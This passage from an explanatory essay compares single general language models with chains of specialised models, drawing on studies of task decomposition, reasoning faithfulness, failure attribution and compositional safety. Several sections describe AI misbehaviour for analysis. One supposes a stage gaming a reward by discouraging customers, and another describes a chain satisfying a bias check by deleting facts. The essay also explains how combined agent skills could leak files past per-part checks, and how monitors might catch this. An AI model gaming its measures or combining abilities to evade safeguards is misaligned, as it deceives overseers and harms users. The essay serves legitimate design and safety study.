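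A large general model did far better than either, reaching 0.62 with nine separate prompts and three examples in each. On one interview question, switching from a single prompt to this arrangement and cleaning the transcripts raised agreement from 0.363 to 0.533. Splitting the task seems to have helped here, but fine-tuning small models for the parts wasn't worthwhile.

### Two calls against five roles

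More stages can also make a system worse. In *Two Calls Beat Five Agents*, Prajapati and Mohite (2026) built a chain in which one model played five roles: restating the problem, planning, solving, checking and giving the final answer. They compared it with self-refinement, in which the model answers and then reviews its own answer. Every system used prompted Qwen2.5-7B on a home computer. They tested the systems on 500 school mathematics problems and 164 short programming tasks.

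| Method | Mathematics | Tokens | Programming | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call, basic prompt | 75.0% | 295 | 96.3% | 466 |
| Five roles, passing JSON | 45.0% | 8,688 | 56.0% | 9,726 |
| Five roles, passing plain text | 82.0% | 3,098 | 81.7% | 3,881 |
| Two calls, first version | 86.2% | 416 | 66.5% | 1,260 |
| Two calls, revised version | Not tested | – | 95.1% | 453 |

The JSON results come from smaller samples of 200 and 50 problems. On mathematics, two calls beat the best five-role chain by about four points, used less than a seventh of the tokens, and took 6.5 seconds per problem instead of 30.

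The second call contributed very little, however. It reviewed the first call's answers, fixing five and spoiling one. The first call alone got 85.4% of the mathematics problems right, ten points better than the basic single call, because it had a different prompt.

On programming, the review fixed four answers and broke 51. Its instructions required the model always to write out the final function, so the model often rewrote code that already worked. The revised version avoided this by skipping the review on 163 of the 164 tasks.

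Prajapati and Mohite blame the poor JSON results on malformed output, which left later roles with fragments to interpret. Fine-tuned stages should produce less malformed output, since fine-tuning made output formats very reliable in Huang and colleagues' experiment on card payments. But the chain would still need five calls, and a later stage could still spoil a correct answer.

Other studies of prompted models also find that a single model does well in a fair comparison. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared one model with five multi-model designs, giving each the same number of tokens for reasoning. The single model did at least as well unless it had too much trouble using the information in its context. In the mathematics tests of *The Decomposition Tax*, a single request also usually beat the chain.

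*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) had one model carry out all the steps of a multi-agent workflow in a single conversation. This worked about as well as using several agents built on the same model, and took less computation because the model could reuse what it had already computed. A chain that switches between ordinary adapters loses most of that saving.

### Keeping the models up to date

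Belcak and colleagues estimate that retraining a small model takes a few hours on a graphics processor, so a company could retrain one overnight to correct a fault. Labelling data and testing the model take much longer. If the telephone company changes its base model, it has to retrain and retest three adapters and then test the whole chain. It can still use the same datasets, so they are worth keeping in order.

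A model trained on all the subtasks needs only one training run, but a change to one subtask can affect the others. Laskar and colleagues tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter model on four tasks in turn, starting with classifying requests. After the fourth task, its accuracy at classifying requests was 25.9%, compared with 99.5% for a model trained only on that task. With LoRA, its accuracy was 78.6%. It is safer to retrain on all the data together and retest every subtask. With separate models, the company can retrain the classifier without changing the other two, although the drafting stage still has to handle any new label.

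Separate models need reliable routing when letters of different kinds go to different specialists. Laskar and colleagues' specialist in chatbot responses scored 18.1 on questions about the help pages, far below the 49.0 of the model it started from. They found a cheap partial remedy, which is to average the specialist's weights with those of the base model:

merged weights = α × specialist + (1 − α) × base.

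With α at 0.5, scores on other tasks rose by 7 to 16 points for models with at least 4 billion parameters. Average scores on the specialists' own tasks fell by 2.6 points at most, and in some cases rose.

A prompted general model needs some upkeep too, because its provider may replace it, and the company will then have to test its prompts again. A company that holds its own copy of a small model's weights can keep using the model as long as it likes. A company that fine-tunes through a provider's service doesn't have this advantage, as OpenAI's customers have found.

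### What remains when one model can do the whole task

The strongest general models of December 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Replying to a customer about a duplicate charge is much easier, so difficulty is no longer a good reason for the company to split that task among several models, as it was with the GPT-3 of 2022.

The company can also get readable intermediate results without separate models. It could ask one general model to write the label and the form before the reply in a single response, and have a program check the label and form. But the model will already have written the reply by the time the program finds a mistake. If the company makes three requests to the same model instead, the program can check the form before the model starts drafting.

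Narrow fine-tuned models still have advantages. They cost less when there are many letters to process, and small ones can run on a phone or a company's own computers, which matters if the letters are confidential. They may also be more accurate when the right answer depends on conventions that are hard to explain in a prompt, as with Celikik and colleagues' grammar model, although that model needed a very large dataset.

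### Which design suits which task

A strong general model with a good prompt is the best starting point and often the best final choice. It suits a company with under a few hundred thousand letters a year, few labelled examples, or policies that change every month. It also handles unusual letters best.

An end-to-end model makes sense when the company has a large archive of good replies and nobody needs to see the intermediate steps. The archive has to reflect current policy, because the model will learn whatever the clerks used to do.

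If the company has labels for the steps as well, it should normally try one model trained on all the subtasks before it builds a chain. Laskar and colleagues' results suggest that the single model will be about a point less accurate than a chain at most model sizes, but the company will have only one model to run.

Separate models are worth the extra upkeep when the subtasks are stable, each has plenty of examples, and the volume is high. The case for them is stronger when the subtasks interfere with each other in training, or when different teams need to update them at different times. Even then, it's probably best to train one model on the whole task first, then specialise copies of it.

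The company can choose differently for each stage. Classifying letters is narrow, frequent and easy to check, so a small model could do it and pass uncertain cases to a general model. Drafting replies is varied and harder to check, so the general model could keep doing it.

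## Does control over the parts give control over the whole?

A chain of models gives an overseer more to inspect and change, but that doesn't guarantee control over the final result. Correcting an intermediate output may leave the final one unchanged, and stages that all pass their own tests can still produce a bad result together.

The person responsible for a chain can read what passes between its stages. A clerk at the telephone company can notice that a form has "May" instead of "March" before the reply goes out. The company can also correct one stage without retraining the rest, and limit each model's inputs and outputs, for instance by hiding the customer's name from the classifier.

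### The AI Chains study

*AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2022) reported an early test of these benefits, a user study from 2021. Twenty people at a large software company, none of them machine-learning experts, either rewrote blunt feedback on a presentation as a friendly review with suggestions or made English–French flashcards for a trip to Paris. Each person did their task twice, once with a ready-made chain of prompts and once with a single box for prompts. Both versions used the same model, which the researchers did not fine-tune for the tasks.

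| Measure | Single box | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of control, out of 7 | 4.5 | 6.2 |
| Result matched the goal, out of 7 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Reran the model without changing anything | 51% | 36% |
| Edits that refined the model's output | 41% | 77% |

Participants also rated the chain as more transparent. Two judges, who didn't know which version had produced each result, preferred the chain's results 85% and 80% of the time.

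The ratings show how much control people felt they had, and the judges' preferences show the quality of the results. Neither shows how often people could get a particular change they wanted, such as one more suggestion without changing the rest of the review. The record of edits comes closest, but people can edit a lot without getting what they want. Four participants had trouble seeing how a change to one step would affect the final result.

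The researchers had also worked out the chain's steps in advance. People using the single box started with prompts that worked reasonably well but had to organise the steps themselves.

Nine participants felt freer to edit one part because they didn't expect the change to affect the others. But Yoon and Kim found that correcting one stage made their whole chain worse on most models.

### Supervising the process

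*The spectrum* (2022), by Ought, a research group that worked on using AI to support reasoning, makes a more ambitious argument for dividing up a task. It contrasts supervising outcomes, which means adjusting a system until its final results score well, with supervising the process, which means judging whether each step is the right thing to do. For example, engineers had no record of similar telescopes to rely on, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them.

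Ought gave two reasons to prefer supervising the process. Some outcomes, such as the effects of a policy over several decades, come too late to train on. A system that learns from a score may also find ways to raise the score without doing what people wanted. If the telephone company rewarded its drafting stage for reducing follow-up letters, the stage might learn to write replies so discouraging that customers give up. Training it on replies that experienced clerks approve of would remove that incentive.

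One of Ought's examples closely resembles a chain of narrow fine-tuned models. Separate networks turn a question into search queries, search results into extracts, and long answers into summaries. Each network learns from people's demonstrations or feedback on its own step. Ought warned that training such parts together on the final result would usually improve the result but make the parts hard to interpret, as later happened to the English messages in Lee and colleagues' translation chain.

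*Thoughts on process-based supervision* traces the idea through Ought to the researcher Paul Christiano, and notes that people now also call it MONA, for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* found that a model trained to grade each step of a solution was much more reliable than one trained only on final answers. OpenAI added that nobody knew how far the result would hold outside mathematics, where steps are unusually easy to check.

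Ought's argument depends on people being able to judge the steps and on the steps together accomplishing the right task. For example, a clerk might approve every label, form and reply without noticing that nobody sends the refunds. Ought also acknowledged that in vision and language, systems trained on outcomes had mostly replaced more structured ones because they worked better.

### Does the answer depend on the written steps?

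Reading a model's intermediate steps helps an overseer only if the answer depends on them. Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen et al., 2023) tested whether splitting a question makes a model's reasoning more faithful. The researchers prompted one general model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, to answer 1,200 multiple-choice questions. The model reasoned step by step, wrote and answered subquestions in a single response, or answered each subquestion in a separate request. For example, to decide whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, it could ask when each band formed and then compare the dates.

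The researchers planted a mistake in the reasoning, let the model continue from there, and checked whether its final answer changed. They also tried having the user suggest a wrong answer in the question.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by a planted mistake | Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions in one response | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
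| Subquestions in separate requests | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Separate requests made the reasoning more faithful on both measures, but accuracy was about four points lower than with step-by-step reasoning. The last column is good evidence for limiting the information given to each stage. A request for only the date The Shins formed doesn't contain the user's suggestion, so the suggestion can't affect the date. It can still influence the requests that divide the question and combine the answers, which probably explains the remaining loss. In a different test, where the right answer to every example in the prompt was "A", the three methods differed very little.

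The results for planted mistakes are more ambiguous. If a mistake changes the answer, the model was relying on its reasoning, but it also failed to correct the mistake. A chain can therefore become both easier to interpret and more vulnerable to errors.

Later work supports parts of this. *Researchy Questions* (2024) largely confirmed that splitting short multi-step questions gives more accurate answers than answering them directly, and found that separate requests scored best on long-form questions. According to *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026), splitting a question doesn't supply facts that a model lacks, but it does help the model indicate that it lacks them. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites evidence that the plans models write before acting may be plausible justifications for their actions rather than the cause.

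### Corrections that don't reach the answer

Someone who corrects a model's intermediate result expects the final answer to change with it. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens in 12 general models, using prompting for the main experiment. In each task, a fixed rule determines the final answer from the intermediate result. In one, the model marks a student's chemistry answer against a checklist, and the grade depends only on which items it ticks.

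If M is the checklist and C is the rule, the grade should be C(M). When the researchers change the checklist to M*, the grade should become C(M*). The table shows averages calculated from the published results for each model.

| Task | Answer matched the model's own intermediate result | Answer matched both before and after an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 63% | 46% |
| Checking factual claims | 70% | 46% |
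| Checking statements against tables | 29% | 22% |
| Predicting what a program will output | 46% | 23% |

Models generally followed an edit that introduced an error more often than one that corrected an error. This is discouraging because an overseer mostly wants to make corrections. But the comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers could correct only the cases the model had got wrong, and those were probably harder.

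Some failures occurred because the model applied the rule incorrectly. Most of the gap disappeared when the model only had to pass the edited result to a program that applied the rule. But in the programming task, some models seem to have worked out the answer from the original code and ignored the edited steps. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score fell from 66% to 24%.

These models still had access to the original input, as a drafting stage does if it receives the customer's letter along with the form. Re-grounding therefore lets the drafting stage fix a wrong form, but it also lets the stage ignore a clerk's correction and go back to its own interpretation of the letter.

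Telling the models to trust the edited result gave inconsistent improvements. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer answers that followed the edits raised its score from 52% to 73% on chemistry grading. On factual claims, the score went from 31% to 29%, even though accuracy rose from 63% to 92%. The telephone company would do better to have an ordinary program copy the refund amount from the form into the reply.

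### Finding the stage at fault

When a reply is wrong, the company needs to know which stage to fix. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tested chains of three prompted models on 673 multiple-choice questions. A planner proposed an answer, an executor answered after seeing the proposal, and a critic could revise the result.

Barrak reports that most failures the later models didn't repair began with the planner. This is partly because of how the study assigned blame. It blamed the critic for changing the executor's right answer to a wrong one, and the executor for doing the same to the planner's. It blamed the planner for every other failure, including those on questions too hard for all three models. The method also requires the right answers, which a company won't have for new letters.

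The study also compared simple chains with "accountable" ones, which check each output and pass it on in a consistent format. The table shows the chains that used the same model in all three roles.

| Model | Questions | Model alone | Simple chain | Accountable chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Exams | 43.7% | 57.4% | 77.2% |
| GPT-4o | Python | 69.3% | 73.2% | 89.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | Exams | 58.2% | 89.0% | 89.7% |
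| Claude Sonnet | Python | 53.5% | 61.4% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Exams | 92.4% | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Python | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.2% |

Barrak's conclusion that unstructured chains do worse than a competent single model holds for only some comparisons. Many of the chains did worse than Gemini alone, but when GPT-4o or Claude filled all three roles, even the simple chain did better than the same model alone.

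The accountable chains usually did better still, by as much as 36 points, though the gains on a third set of questions, about logic, were under four points. Better handoffs may not explain the largest gains, because Claude, as planner in the accountable chains, got about 96% of the Python questions right before handing anything on, compared with 53.5% when it worked alone. Much of the improvement probably came from how questions were presented or answers were read in the chain. The accountable chains also cost two to three times as much as a single model.

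Tracing a fault is harder without a right answer for each stage. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 systems of prompted models. They blamed each failure on the earliest error whose correction would have led to success. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the failures and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automatic methods identified the right model in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%.

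Newer models do better but are still unreliable. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on the same collection.

| Records | Right model or role | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, about 9 steps | 57–67% | 43–52% |
| Longer, about 29 steps | 57–82% | 25–39% |

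The scores for longer records are consistent with only 28 test cases, so the differences between models there don't mean much.

Better records make it easier to trace a failure to its source. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 220 failures for which they had recorded each step's full input as well as its output. Their main method identified the component responsible 66% of the time and the step responsible 30% of the time, compared with 56% and 19% without the inputs. A company should therefore store exactly what each stage received, including its instructions.

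Chen and colleagues also defined blame differently from Zhang and colleagues. If an extraction stage writes the wrong month and a later checker should have caught it, Chen and colleagues blame the checker. Zhang and colleagues would blame the extraction stage, because correcting the month would have prevented the failure. Both definitions are useful, since the company could improve either stage, but it has to choose one before it compares fault rates.

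Most of these systems were long, loosely organised conversations, and a chain with three fixed stages should be easier to diagnose. The telephone company could replace the classifier's label with a correct one and rerun the later stages. If the reply is still wrong, it could do the same with the extraction form. If the reply is still wrong with both corrected, either the drafting stage is at fault or the form leaves out something the reply needs.

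### Good stages in a bad chain

A chain of models can fail even when every stage does its job, because the chain as a whole serves the wrong goal. The telephone company wants to settle complaints, but its stages only sort letters, fill in forms and write replies. They could answer every letter about a double charge politely and accurately without anyone sending a refund.

The system can also break a rule even when each stage passes its own test. Suppose refunds above £50 need a manager's approval. The extraction stage correctly records a request for £80, and the drafting stage writes a well-written letter promising to pay it. This breaks the rule, but neither stage's test would catch it because neither checks for approval.

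Other dangers appear only when the parts are combined. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) describes a policy that forbids any single add-on for an AI coding assistant from both reading files and sending data over the network. The policy allows an add-on that only reads files and another that only sends data, but an assistant with both installed could leak private files.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a general version of this point. Two agents that can't reach a forbidden result separately may reach it by combining their abilities. Testing the parts separately therefore can't guarantee a safe whole, but the proof doesn't show how often real systems fail this way. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) notes that a monitor able to read every agent's context would reduce the problem to checking a single agent. Such a monitor may be impossible when the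 agents belong to different organisations, but the telephone company controls all its stages and could build one.

A stage's score can also be a poor guide to the final result. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared 113 versions of a system that searches documents and writes answers from them. Search quality had almost no correlation (−0.01) with how well the retrieved text supported the answers. This correlation pools all the versions and could hide a relationship within some groups, but a better search score doesn't necessarily mean better-supported answers.

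Even the order of the stages can matter. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) prompted models to judge invented loan applications in four roles, such as risk manager and consumer advocate. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the approval rate ranged from 67% to over 95% depending on the order of the roles. An appendix gives a wider range, of 59 points.

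In another design, the four roles voted separately and a judge model made the decision. The small model approved about 98% of all applications, including 95% of those from people with poor credit. Approving nearly everyone reduced the differences between demographic groups, so the system looked fair, but it barely distinguished risky loans from safe ones. A 70-billion-parameter model did better, approving 75% of applicants with poor credit and 90% of those with good credit. Size clearly mattered in this case, although Bajaj and colleagues argue that fairness depends on how the models interact and not on their size.

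### Removing a bias and a fact

The debiasing chain built by Helland and colleagues could fail in a similar way, by satisfying its measure of bias at the expense of the sentence's meaning. Consider an invented sentence: "Women, with their natural gift for caring, were the hospital's only nurses and earned half a porter's wage." It might go through the chain like this:

1. The classifier correctly labels it as benevolent sexism.
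2. The extractor picks out "Women, with their natural gift for caring", which contains the stereotype.
3. The rewriter returns "Dedicated staff were the hospital's only nurses and earned half a porter's wage."
4. The classifier finds no bias, so the loop ends.

The new sentence would meet Helland and colleagues' standard for success, but readers no longer learn that the badly paid nurses were women. A careful editor would have removed only the stereotype and written "Women were the hospital's only nurses and earned half a porter's wage."

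The loop could make this problem worse. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags the careful editor's version because it mentions women and low pay. The easiest way to pass the check might then be to remove the women. Ought warned about this kind of pressure from a flawed score, although here it comes from repeated attempts, without retraining any model.

Listing the requirements for the whole task shows which ones the stages' own tests leave out.

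| Requirement | Stage whose test covers it |
|---|---|
| Recognise the type of bias | Classifier |
| Find the biased words | Extractor |
| Replace them with unbiased words | Rewriter |
| Keep the facts | None |
| Leave direct quotations alone | None |

A gate at the end of the chain could compare the final sentence with the original and reject any rewrite that loses a fact. It should still allow rewrites that remove the stereotype. People should check a sample of its decisions, including some sentences where gender is essential to the meaning.

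The developer also has to score both requirements on the same sentences. If 91% of rewrites remove the bias and 90% keep the facts, the share that do both could be anywhere from 81% to 90%.
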